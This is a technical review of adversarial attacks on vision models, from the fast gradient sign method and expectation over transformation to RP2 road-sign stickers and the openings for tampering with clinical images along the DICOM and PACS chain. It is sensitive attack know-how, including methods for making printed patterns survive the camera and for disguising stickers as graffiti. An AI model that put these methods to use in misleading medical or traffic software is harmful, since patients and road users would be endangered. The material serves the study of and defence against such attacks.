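# Physical adversarial perturbations against vision systems and the deliberate manipulation of clinical imaging

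## How image classifiers are fooled and how a clinical image reaches them

An adversarial perturbation is a change made to an input so that a machine-learning model answers wrongly while a person would still judge the input correctly. The idea is older than modern image recognition. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace it through work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two teams independently worked out how to compute such changes for neural networks. Researchers have since fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

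Those are physical attacks, which change the object, the lighting or the camera so that an ordinary photograph produces the wrong answer. A digital attack changes the image data after capture. Medicine is exposed to both because hospitals now run a lot of image-reading software. By December 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 692 AI algorithms for clinical use, 531 of them for radiology, according to *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024).

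### From pixels to an answer

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel, so a picture of 800 by 600 pixels has 1,440,000 numbers. An image classifier is a function that takes those numbers and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer.

Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a computer vision lecture, works through a very small example in which a linear classifier labels an image of four grey pixels as cat, dog or ship. The pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. Each class has a constant and one weight per pixel. To score a class, the classifier multiplies each pixel value by its weight, then adds the products and the constant. For dog, the weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the constant is 3.2, so the score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. Cat scores −96.8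 and ship 60.75 (the slide prints 61.95, which omits the constant), so the classifier chooses dog, the class with the highest score. A further step, called softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which people usually read as the model's confidence.

If an attacker can raise or lower each pixel by one level, he can shift the gap between the dog and ship scores by at most 4.75 points. The gap is about 377 points, so changes this small to a four-pixel image cannot alter the classification.

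*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a short piece of algebra to show why small changes to each pixel can raise a classifier's score much more in a large image. Write x for the image, w for the weights of one class and η for the perturbation. The new score is w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η, so the perturbation adds w·η. Suppose no element of η may exceed ε in size. The attacker raises the score most by adding ε to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from each pixel with a negative weight. Every product in w·η is then positive, and the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The rise therefore grows with n even though ε stays the same.

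If every weight has size 0.01, changing each of the 1,440,000 numbers in the 800 by 600 photograph by one level out of 255 moves the score by 14,400 points, provided every change pushes it the same way. If the attacker chooses the directions at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.01 × √1,440,000, or 12 points. Whether 14,400 points is enough depends on the gap between the classes, but the ratio of 1,200 to one explains why a linear classifier can tolerate random noise and still fail on a designed pattern of the same strength.

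Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% on perturbed ones. The perturbation was visible, since ε was a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read such digits easily. The researchers also show an image that GoogLeNet, a deep network for ordinary photographs, classified differently after a perturbation with ε at about the smallest step that an 8-bit picture can record.

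Deep networks are not linear, so the attack uses a linear approximation. The loss J measures how wrong the network's answer is, and training minimizes it. Its gradient with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss. The "fast gradient sign method" changes every pixel by ε in that direction, in a single step, which gives the perturbation η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

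The method works, but it is less clear that linearity is the reason. The sum above is exact for a linear classifier but only an intuition for deeper models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly in the neighbourhood of an image and found it false for the networks studied. Clean images and their perturbed versions lay on different linear pieces of the function, and the attack direction crossed more boundaries between pieces than a random direction did. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features that do not match human perception.

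### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, nobody can test a claim that a model is safe, because no experiment could contradict it.

Let C(x) be the class that the model assigns to image x, and let y be the correct class. An untargeted attack succeeds when the altered image x′ is given any wrong class, so that C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class t, so that C(x′) = t. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) sets out both conditions this way. The difference is large when a model has a thousand classes, but it disappears when there are only two, as in many medical classifiers, because only one wrong answer is possible. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust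 Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, use "directional" for what others call targeted, and give the example of pushing a malignant tumour towards "benign". Their own models sort chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs into two classes each.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most see the model's outputs, sometimes with scores and sometimes only the final label. The attacker can still search for a perturbation by trial and error, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per attack. Another option is to train a surrogate model to stand in for the target, compute a perturbation on it and hope that the perturbation also fools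 the target.

That hope rests on transferability, the tendency of a perturbation made for one model to fool another. Perturbations do transfer, but they succeed less often than against the model they were made for. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, one kind of network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images when the attack used its own gradients, and 40.9% when the perturbations came from a differently trained network. Medical models may be easier than most to imitate. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that nearly all of the most successful published medical models started from the same small set of networks, pretrained on everyday photographs.

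Most research limits how much the attacker may change an image by requiring D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′, and ε is the limit. The distance is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit is a poor match for real attackers, but they defend it as a minimum, arguing that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. An adversarial patch, which is not held to such a limit, is a visible, confined pattern that changes the model's output when someone places it in the scene or the image.

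Papers report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of test images on which the attack produces the wrong answer. This rate depends on the denominator. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those 800. The success rate is 50% if the count includes only images the model originally got right, and 40% if it includes them all. The error rate under attack is 60%, because it also includes the 200 original mistakes. Carlini and colleagues note that practice varies. Even rates with matching denominators may not be comparable, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against comparing success rates across different threat models or objectives.

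### The path of a clinical image

A hospital scan passes through many machines before anyone reads it. Once a scan is ordered for a patient, the scanner retrieves the patient's details from an electronic worklist, and a technologist runs the scan. For a tissue specimen, a slide scanner captures the image.

The result is a DICOM file. DICOM is both a file format and a set of network protocols, and according to its own overview, almost every radiology, cardiology imaging and radiotherapy device uses it. DICOM's *Key Concepts* page describes the file as a list of attributes that includes the patient's name and ID as well as the pixels, so that the image cannot be separated from the patient's details by mistake. Protecting the file against deliberate changes requires separate security features. The scanner sends the file over the hospital network to the picture archiving and communication system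 (PACS), whose servers store images and distribute them to the workstations.

What happens when AI joins this chain depends on the hospital. Chatterjee and colleagues describe one working system in detail, at a US health system with several hospitals, where software screens abdominal CT scans for fatty liver:

1. The technologist marks the scan as complete, and the archive checks the billing code to see whether the scan qualifies.
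2. The PACS sends a copy to a server in Microsoft's cloud, over a private connection.
3. Software on the server checks the slice thickness, outlines the liver and spleen, and computes the average density of each.
4. The server returns pictures with the outlines drawn in, which the radiologist can check in the PACS.
5. The measurements travel separately to the reporting software. The radiologist calls up a template, and the numbers fill themselves in.

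In the sample report, the liver measures 30 units and the spleen 49. The difference of −19 is below the threshold of −10, so the report records fatty liver as present. Over 60 days, the system processed 991 scans, taking an average of 2.8 minutes each. Network errors prevented the results from arriving for about a fifth of them, so a missing AI result in a hospital is not necessarily a sign of tampering.

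At step 2 the image splits into two copies, so the effect of tampering depends on where it happens. If somebody alters the file in the PACS before the transfer, both the software and the radiologist get the altered version. A change made on the cloud server misleads only the software, because the radiologist's original stays intact. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) lists three openings for a digital attack: the data before the model reads them, the systems that process images, and the transfer between systems. Hospital security people list more. Keen, in *Radiology vs. ransomware*, a September 2026 report from an imaging informatics meeting, includes order entry, the scanner, the archive, the workstation and the writing of the report.

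There may also be more than one model along the way. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes software that helps choose the right examination, moves urgent scans up the reading list and structures the finished report. In a skin-cancer app on a phone, by contrast, the image may go from the camera to the model and the answer to the screen with no PACS or doctor in between.

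### Photographs and reconstructed scans

Unlike a CT scanner, a phone camera records light coming off a surface, as does a dermatoscope, the lit magnifier that doctors hold against the skin. Each spot on the skin corresponds to a small group of pixels, so a pen mark beside a mole or a sticker on the lens changes the picture in a predictable place. Anyone who can touch the patient or the device can make such a change. It is easier to make a mark that keeps its effect when photographed in a clinic than on a road sign because, as Finlayson and colleagues observe, medical images are taken with standard positioning and exposure.

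A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, measures how much gets through along each line, and computes the slices from those measurements. An MRI scanner also computes its images, from radio signals that the tissue gives off in a magnetic field. Every pixel in a slice depends on many measurements, and in CT each measurement depends on everything along its line. To put a chosen pattern on a slice by changing the scene, an attacker would need material of the right density at the right places in or around the body. Ink on the skin barely absorbs X-rays. Metal shows up, but as streaks that are hard to shape into a chosen pattern. An ordinary chest X-ray falls between a photograph and a CT slice. It is a single shadow picture, and a dense object taped to the chest appears where it lies.

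The practical way to attack CT and MRI is digital, through the finished image file or the software that computes it. That software increasingly includes its own neural networks. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes PACS layouts that put a deep-learning reconstruction next to a conventional one. Keen reports that the neuroradiologist Reza Forghani counts AI in reconstruction among the security risks.

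### Four things that get confused

There are at least four ways the data could lead a model to classify a photograph of a melanoma as benign, apart from ordinary model error.

Somebody may have added an adversarial perturbation. A dermatologist who looks at the altered photograph still sees a melanoma.

Content tampering changes what an image shows, as when somebody retouches a photograph so that a melanoma looks like a harmless mole. It misleads the dermatologist as well as the classifier. Carlini and colleagues exclude changes that alter an image's meaning from the study of adversarial examples. This distinction is harder to draw in medicine than with photographs of cats and dogs, because specialists disagree about borderline images, so whether a person would still judge an image correctly depends on the person. Generative models add to the difficulty because they can produce what *Text-Guided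 Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* calls "clinically plausible adversarial examples". If such an image shows a disease that the patient does not have, it is content tampering, even if its makers call it an adversarial example.

An attacker may also corrupt the model and leave the photograph untouched. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters examples in the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. In one variety, the backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to the training examples and later places the same trigger in the image. A sticker used as the trigger could look just like an adversarial patch. Poisoning requires access to the training process and is not covered below.

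Finally, hair, surgical ink or the edge of a bandage can end up in the frame and mislead a model without anyone intending it. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska found that random noise only a few percent strong barely changes a model's score on a clean medical image. Unlike that noise, an ink line has a shape and a position, and a model may respond to both. A surgeon may have drawn the line to mark a lesion for removal, but the same line is a physical attack if somebody chose it for its effect on the software, and the photograph alone may not show why it was drawn.

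## How a perturbation is made to survive printing and the camera

An attacker who perturbs a stored image knows exactly which pixel values the classifier will receive. When the same pattern is on a road sign or a face, the light, the camera and software alter it before it reaches the classifier.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) describes the obstacles to attacking a classifier that reads road signs. The distance and angle between the camera and the sign keep changing, and so does the light. Dirt can cover part of the sign or the lens. The camera image is rarely the size the classifier needs, so software rescales it, which blends neighbouring pixels. Most digital attacks change every pixel, including the background, but a physical attacker can stick things only on the sign, not on the trees and buildings behind it. The camera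 may also fail to pick up a change of only one or two intensity levels per pixel.

The camera also changes the image. *ISPCloak* (2026), a paper on hiding deepfakes from detectors, explains that the sensor's raw signal contains noise, only some of which depends on how much light arrives. The camera's image signal processor then turns the raw signal into an ordinary photograph through a series of non-linear steps.

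Printing and scanning can change an image's pixels more than the perturbation does. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, the 2016 study with the printed spectacle frames, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues began by computing perturbations spread over a whole face. These fooled a face-recognition network in every digital test while changing each pixel by an average of 1.7 levels out of 255. When the researchers printed a perturbation and scanned it, the pixels were off by an average of 22.9 levels, about 13 times as much.

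### Photographs of printouts

The first systematic test found that many perturbations survive printing and photography even though they are much smaller than the printing error. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 everyday classes and whose internals they knew. They did not adapt the perturbations to survive printing or photography. They printed clean and perturbed images on an office printer, then photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light, pointing it more or less straight at the paper. Software then found QR codes in the corners, straightened the page and cut out each image.

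The study compared three attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. The basic iterative attack repeats that step many times, changing each pixel by one level at a time and by no more than a set limit, ε, in total. The least likely class attack also works in small steps, but it pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

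To measure survival, Kurakin and colleagues defined a destruction rate. Take the images that the network classifies correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed. The destruction rate is the share of these that it classifies correctly again once somebody has printed and photographed the perturbed version. With ε at 16 levels and 102 randomly chosen images per attack, they got these results:

| Attack | Perturbed files classified correctly | Photographs of them classified correctly | Destruction rate |
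|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-class attack was nearly perfect on the digital files but the least effective of the three once the images were printed and photographed. The crude one-step attack remained almost as effective after printing as before. The network misclassified 64% of its photographed images, compared with 20% of the photographs of clean images. The one-step attack still needs a large enough perturbation, since at ε = 2 printing and photographing undid 61% of its successes.

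Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many small steps produce subtler patterns, which depend on exact relations between pixel values. A second experiment, limited to images for which the network gave a wrong class at least 80% probability in digital form, supports this explanation. The destruction rate of the one-step attack fell from 12.5% to 5.1%, as one would expect with such images, but that of the basic iterative attack rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. So an attacker who refines a perturbation until the network is very confident in the wrong class on the digital image may make it less likely to survive printing and photographing.

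They also applied single distortions by computer to 1,000 images. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successes of the first two attacks and fewer than 20% of the third's. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80–90% for the iterative attacks. This may be why an attack can survive a printing error of more than 20 levels, because printing a whole area too dark is more like a change in brightness than like noise.

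The set-up made the attack easier because the view was nearly straight on and the perturbation covered the entire picture, including the background. Evtimov and colleagues point out that to repeat the attack on a road, an attacker would have to put a printed background behind the sign.

### Averaging over viewing conditions

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the viewing conditions into the calculation itself. They call the method "expectation over transformation". Let x be the original image or surface pattern and x′ the attacker's version. Let g be one random draw of conditions, such as a rotation of 10 degrees with slightly dim light, so that g(x′) is the picture the classifier receives. The attacker looks for the x′ that minimizes

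the average over g of [ J(g(x′), t) + λ · d(g(x′), g(x)) ].

J(g(x′), t) is the loss measured against the target class t. It is small when the network classifies the input as t, so the attacker lowers it, whereas the untargeted fast gradient sign method raises the loss for the correct class. The second term, d, is the visible difference between the altered and original objects under the same conditions, measured in a colour space that roughly matches human perception. The constant λ sets the weight given to that difference.

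The attacker can't compute an average over every possible view, so they estimate it by sampling. At each step, the program draws some viewing conditions at random, computes the gradient of the loss under each one, and adjusts the pattern in the average direction. The transformations must therefore be differentiable, which is easy to arrange for rotation, scaling and brightness. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues used a simple 3D rendering in which, for a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel is a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface pattern, plus a constant.

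To see what averaging does, suppose there are only two views of a sign, near and far. For each view, the margin m is the score of the correct class minus that of the target class, so the attack succeeds when m is negative. With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + eᵐ), which is almost zero when m is far below zero and grows as m rises.

| Pattern | Margin near | Margin far | Loss near | Loss far | Mean loss |
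|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +1 | 0.05 | 1.31 | 0.68 |
| B | −1 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

An attacker who tunes the pattern for the near view alone chooses A, which fails from far away. Minimizing the mean over both views leads instead to B, which works at both distances, though by a smaller margin than A in the near view.

In their test on flat images, Athalye and colleagues varied the scale from 0.9 to 1.4 and the rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, added noise, and shifted the position and brightness. They assigned each of 1,000 images a random target class and tested its perturbed version under 1,000 random draws of these changes. On average, the network classified the perturbed image as the target class in 96.4% of draws. Under the same conditions, it classified the clean originals correctly in only 70.0% of draws.

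For 3D-printed objects, the researchers simulated a much wider range of conditions. They let the light halve or double. To represent the 3D printer's errors, they also let each colour channel be up to 30% too strong or too weak. They then took 100 photographs of each object from many sides. The network labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 of them and something else wrong in 16. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 and something else wrong in 31. The researchers described their simulation of printing and lighting as crude, so the conditions in the calculation evidently do not have to match reality closely.

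A perturbation generally has to be larger to survive a wider range of conditions, and the method does not guarantee that it will work outside the chosen range.

### The objective of Robust Physical Perturbations

Evtimov and colleagues developed their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, at about the same time and for flat road signs. It also averages over conditions, but it adds restrictions on where the pattern may go and which colours it may contain. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes

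λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + the average over i of J(xᵢ + Aᵢ(M·δ), t).

The first term penalizes large changes, so a larger λ gives a fainter pattern. M is the mask, a grid with a 1 wherever the attacker may change the sign and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying δ by M pixel by pixel removes any change outside the permitted area, including the background. The double bars give the size of the remaining change. With p = 1 (the L1 norm), this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 (the L2 norm), it is the square root of the sum of their squares.

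The non-printability score (NPS), which Sharif and colleagues introduced for their spectacle frames, penalizes colours that a printer cannot produce. A colour's score is the product of its distances from each printable colour. If only black (0) and white (1) are printable, a mid-grey of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a light grey of 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Black and white score 0, because one of their distances is zero. Minimizing the score therefore pushes every shade towards a printable one.

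Sharif and colleagues add up the scores of all the pixels. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues define the RP2 version in the *Supplemental material of "Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification"*. It counts each distinct colour once, however much of the sign it covers. In both versions, scores from different palettes are not comparable. If the printer in the example could also produce 0.5, the score for shade 0.9 would drop from 0.09 to 0.036, although its nearest printable shade would still be 0.1 away.

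The third term is the average loss over pictures xᵢ of the sign under different conditions. Some are real photographs taken from various distances and angles and in various light. Others are synthetic variations made by cropping the photographs, changing their brightness or distorting them. Real photographs include effects of the camera and the light that the researchers would otherwise have to model. Athalye and colleagues object that taking and preparing so many photographs takes a lot of work, and that the approach does not extend to solid objects, where there is no simple mapping from the surface pattern to the photograph.

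The attacker will make only one set of stickers, but the sign appears larger, smaller or tilted from picture to picture. The alignment function Aᵢ transforms the perturbation to match the sign in each picture, so that it always lands on the same part of the sign. Without it, the calculation would treat the stickers as fixed to a place in the frame instead of to the sign.

### Where the stickers go and what they look like

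The attacker still has to choose the mask, which Evtimov and colleagues do in two stages. They first let the mask cover the whole sign and compute the perturbation with the L1 norm, which tends to concentrate the change in the few places where the classifier is most sensitive. They then draw a smaller mask over those places and compute the perturbation again with the L2 norm.

An example with two pixels shows the reason for switching norms. Suppose raising the first pixel by one unit moves the score by 3, raising the second by one unit moves it by 2, and the attacker needs to move it by 6. If the attacker changes only the first pixel, it must change by 2 units, so the L1 and L2 norms are both 2. Changing the first by 1.38 and the second by 0.92 reduces the L2 norm to its minimum of 1.66 but increases the L1 norm to 2.31. The L1 norm is smallest when only the first pixel changes. Minimizing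 the L1 norm is therefore good for finding a few sensitive spots, and minimizing the L2 norm is good for spreading the change within an area the attacker has already chosen.

A perturbation strong enough for a camera to record from across a street is usually visible to people too. Evtimov and colleagues therefore shape the mask so that the perturbation looks like ordinary vandalism. One version uses the words "love" and "hate", and another uses black and white blocks, which they call abstract art. Drivers see graffiti on signs so often that they are unlikely to think about it, and they can still read the sign. Sharif and colleagues similarly chose spectacles because wearing them is normal and the wearer can deny any intent.

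The classifier in these experiments first shrank every sign to 32 by 32 pixels. This removed any detail much finer than a thirtieth of the sign's width, but large blocks remained visible and also suited the disguise. In laboratory tests, the black and white blocks made the classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit from all 15 camera positions.

### What the attacker needs

Both methods require the gradient of the loss, and therefore white-box access to the model. Evtimov and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that an attacker who can query a system can usually train a surrogate for it, and that anyone designing a defence should assume a strong opponent. But they did not test RP2 in the black-box setting.

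The attacker also needs a realistic sample of conditions, including anything the software does to the picture before classifying it. In the main tests, the researchers cropped each photograph by hand so that the sign lined up with the clean images used in the calculation. When they cropped the photographs partly at random instead, the success rate of the black and white blocks fell from 100% to an average of 70%.

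Conditions vary less in a clinic than on a road, so a fainter pattern should be enough in a clinic, given the trade-off that Athalye and colleagues describe.

Even when the sample is good, minimizing the mean loss can favor a pattern that fails in some views. In the two-view example, a pattern C with margins of −5 near and +0.1 far has a mean loss of 0.38, slightly below the 0.39 of pattern B. An attacker who minimizes the mean would choose C, although it fails from far away, because its very strong result up close offsets that failure. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, argue that this is why many printed patterns stop working when the viewpoint or the light changes. Their program searches for the conditions in which the pattern does worst and lowers the loss there. By that standard, B is better than C, because its worst loss is 0.47 and C's is 0.74.

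### Closer models of the printer and the camera

The basic method is still in use. *AdvScene* (2026) lists averaging over transformations, masks, the non-printability score and a smoothness penalty as the common components of physical patch attacks. The smoothness penalty, already part of the spectacle attack, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, because cameras do not capture abrupt changes accurately. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) applies almost the same components to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The researchers pasted the patches into images digitally, so their results do not show how well the patches would work when printed.

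Several recent methods replace rough assumptions about colour with measurements. In *TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, the researchers print a board of reference colours and photograph it. A small neural network then learns how each digital colour will look in a photograph, and the program applies this conversion to the patch at every step of the calculation.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, study roof decals meant to hide a vehicle from a drone's vision software. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found the printable set about 46% less vivid than the evenly spaced palette that such studies often assume. They criticize earlier work, including that of Sharif and colleagues, for scoring printability against a fixed palette instead of the actual printer. The criticism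 applies to anyone who reuses a ready-made palette for a different printer, but it is not quite fair to Sharif and colleagues, who photographed a palette from a printer and reduced it to 30 colours.

In simulation, a duller palette weakened the attack on some models but not on others. Shrestha and colleagues counted only vehicles that the model finds when there is no decal. They measured net success, the share of these vehicles that the model misses with the adversarial decal minus the share it misses with an ordinary decal of the same size. Restricting the calculation to measured colours raised net success on three of six models of one type, by 12 percentage points in the largest case, and lowered it on two of four object detectors. Further tests showed that neither the number of colours nor their vividness explained the difference. Palettes that matched in both but had different hues produced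 net success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%.

Researchers now also model distance explicitly. A decal two metres wide, seen by a drone camera at 5.6 centimetres per pixel, is only about 36 pixels across. If the design is 256 dots wide, about seven of them blend into one colour within the width of each pixel. Shrestha and colleagues therefore blur the design by that amount during the calculation, so that the attack cannot depend on detail the camera will lose. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) address the same problem by repeatedly grouping similar neighbouring pixels into larger patches of colour, which survive rescaling better. They report that the gain in digital tests carried over to printed patches.

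The camera's image signal processor is harder to include, because manufacturers do not publish how it works and a gradient cannot pass through it. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) trains a neural network on pairs of raw and finished images to imitate the processor, so the attacker can compute gradients through the network instead. *ISPCloak* names two later attacks that also include a simulated processor in the calculation, one for printed patches and one for patterns projected onto an object.

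### Using the real printer and camera

An attacker can also avoid simulation by computing the loss from photographs of real printouts. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the experiment of Kurakin and colleagues this way, using six images. The gradient cannot be computed through printing and photography, so the method uses a straight-through estimator, which takes the gradient at the photograph and applies it to the digital file as though the two were identical. With maximum changes of 2 to 16 levels per pixel, the network's accuracy on the photographed images fell to zero in many cases. The same perturbations did poorly as digital files, presumably because the method had tuned them for the distortions of one printer and one camera. The researchers found that distortion from printing was the main obstacle.

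*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) uses a projector instead of a printer. The projector casts a pattern onto the target object, a camera photographs the scene, and a program adjusts the pattern and projects it again. The researchers conclude that learning "must be performed in the physical domain" to ensure that the attack succeeds. But the turtle and the baseball show that simulation can be enough, at least against a single known network. Working on the real object also requires keeping it, or a good copy, in front of the equipment while the calculation runs, which is much easier in a laboratory than on a public road.

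Lou and colleagues instead improve the simulation used to design patterns that cover a whole car and hide it from object detectors. Earlier attacks of this kind mostly relied on driving simulators with simplified lighting. Lou and colleagues build a realistic 3D model of the car from photographs, using a technique that represents a scene as many small translucent blobs. Their version stores the surface's colour and roughness separately from the light falling on it, so the program can change the lighting while it adjusts the pattern. Their attack lowered the detectors' average precision, a standard accuracy measure, by 6.56% more than the best competing attack in simulation and by 6.12% more in physical tests.

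Better modelling does not guarantee that a perturbation will work once printed. Shrestha and colleagues printed their decals, stuck them on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from a distance scaled to match a drone's. The attack failed in all 21 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3% (at 95% confidence). The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the result is consistent both with a correct prediction and with an attack that does not work at all.

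### Patterns from generative models

The methods so far adjust a pattern's colours directly, but a generative model can also produce the pattern. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes a network trained to generate patches for the edges of traffic signs. The training minimizes the classifier's score for the correct sign, averaged over random rotations, sizes and brightness levels. It therefore still uses expectation over transformation, but to optimize the generator rather than a single pattern.

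Other attacks start from diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), several search the model's internal representations of images, rather than pixels, for one that produces an image on which an object detector fails. Because the diffusion model has learned what pictures look like, the result tends to resemble a picture of something rather than coloured noise.

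Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, use a text-to-image model to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that software classifies as a traffic sign. The model generates the disguise as part of the pattern, whereas RP2 disguises its stickers through the shape of the mask. They report an average success rate of 83.3% in physical tests that varied distance, angle, lighting and type of sign. They also found that these patterns need fewer rounds of averaging over transformations than patterns built pixel by pixel.

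This approach is limited by what the generative model has seen in training. Without guidance on style, the success rate was 82.2% for stop signs but only 14.6% for Chinese speed limit signs, which were not in the model's training data. To address this, Ma and colleagues supply a reference image or a description of the style they want.

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) imitates damage instead of graffiti. A generative network learns natural deterioration from worn traffic signs, and the attack then searches for a form of damage that the classifier misreads. Adding the artificially damaged signs to a classifier's training data also made it better at recognizing signs with real damage.

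## Physical attacks on road signs and other everyday objects

In 2017, news sites warned that stickers on road signs could confuse self-driving cars. The RP2 experiments behind those reports used a real stop sign and a moving car, but the car carried only a phone, and the software that misread the sign was a small classifier the researchers had trained themselves. Later work has tested how far the result applies to the software in actual cars.

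### The RP2 tests

A later version of the RP2 paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), gives the full results. LISA-CNN, a four-layer classifier, sorts US road signs into 17 types with 91% accuracy on its test images. GTSRB-CNN sorts German signs with 95.7% accuracy. The researchers had no German stop signs to experiment on, so they trained GTSRB-CNN on US stop signs instead.

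In the stationary test, they photographed clean and altered signs from the same 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They calculated the success rate as

(positions where C(x) = y and C(x′) = t) ÷ (positions where C(x) = y).

Here x and x′ are photographs of the clean and the altered sign from the same position, y is the correct class and t is the target class. Suppose the classifier recognizes the clean sign from 12 of the 15 positions, and the stickers produce the target class from nine of those 12 and from one of the other three. The success rate is then 9/12, or 75%. The result from the other three positions doesn't count because the classifier misclassified the clean sign there. In the actual tests, the classifier recognized the clean signs from every position, so the denominator was 15.

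For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone in a car and drove toward the sign at up to 20 mph, filming from about 250 feet away until they passed it. They then classified every tenth frame. The target class was a speed limit sign, 45 for LISA-CNN and 80 for GTSRB-CNN.

| Classifier | Change to the stop sign | Success, stationary | Success, drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster over the whole sign | 15 of 15 (100%) | 100% |
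| LISA-CNN | Black and white "art" stickers | 15 of 15 (100%) | 84.8% |
| LISA-CNN | "Love" and "hate" graffiti stickers | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | – |
| GTSRB-CNN | Black and white "art" stickers | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |

With only 15 positions, each photograph accounts for almost seven percentage points of the success rate. Some successes were also narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the art stickers' target class a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%. The graffiti failed only at 10 feet or less, where the classifier labeled the sign "stop" four times and "yield" once.

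The method also worked on household objects. A sticker on a microwave caused Inception v3, the network with 1,000 everyday classes, to classify the microwave as a phone in 9 of 10 photographs. A sticker on a coffee mug caused the network to classify the mug as a cash machine in 10 of 14 photographs and as something else incorrect in the other 4.

These were white-box attacks on hand-cropped signs. When the cropping was partly random, the art stickers' targeted success fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still misclassified the signs in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, which is arguably what matters for a stop sign. The road in the drive-by test was straight, so the angle to the sign changed less than it would on a bend.

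### The dispute over detectors

A classifier assigns one label to a whole picture. A car's camera films the whole street, so the software has to find a sign before it can classify it. An object detector does both by proposing boxes around parts of the picture and giving each box a label and a confidence score.

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that physical attacks would not work on a detector in a moving car. They perturbed pictures of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. From half a metre, the detector YOLO found 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those perturbed with an iterative attack. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the perturbed ones, so the perturbation made almost no difference. The researchers also fixed large prints to a real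 stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO labelled one perturbed sign "sports ball" in two frames but otherwise handled the perturbed and clean prints similarly. A car that relies on the majority of recent frames would therefore still stop.

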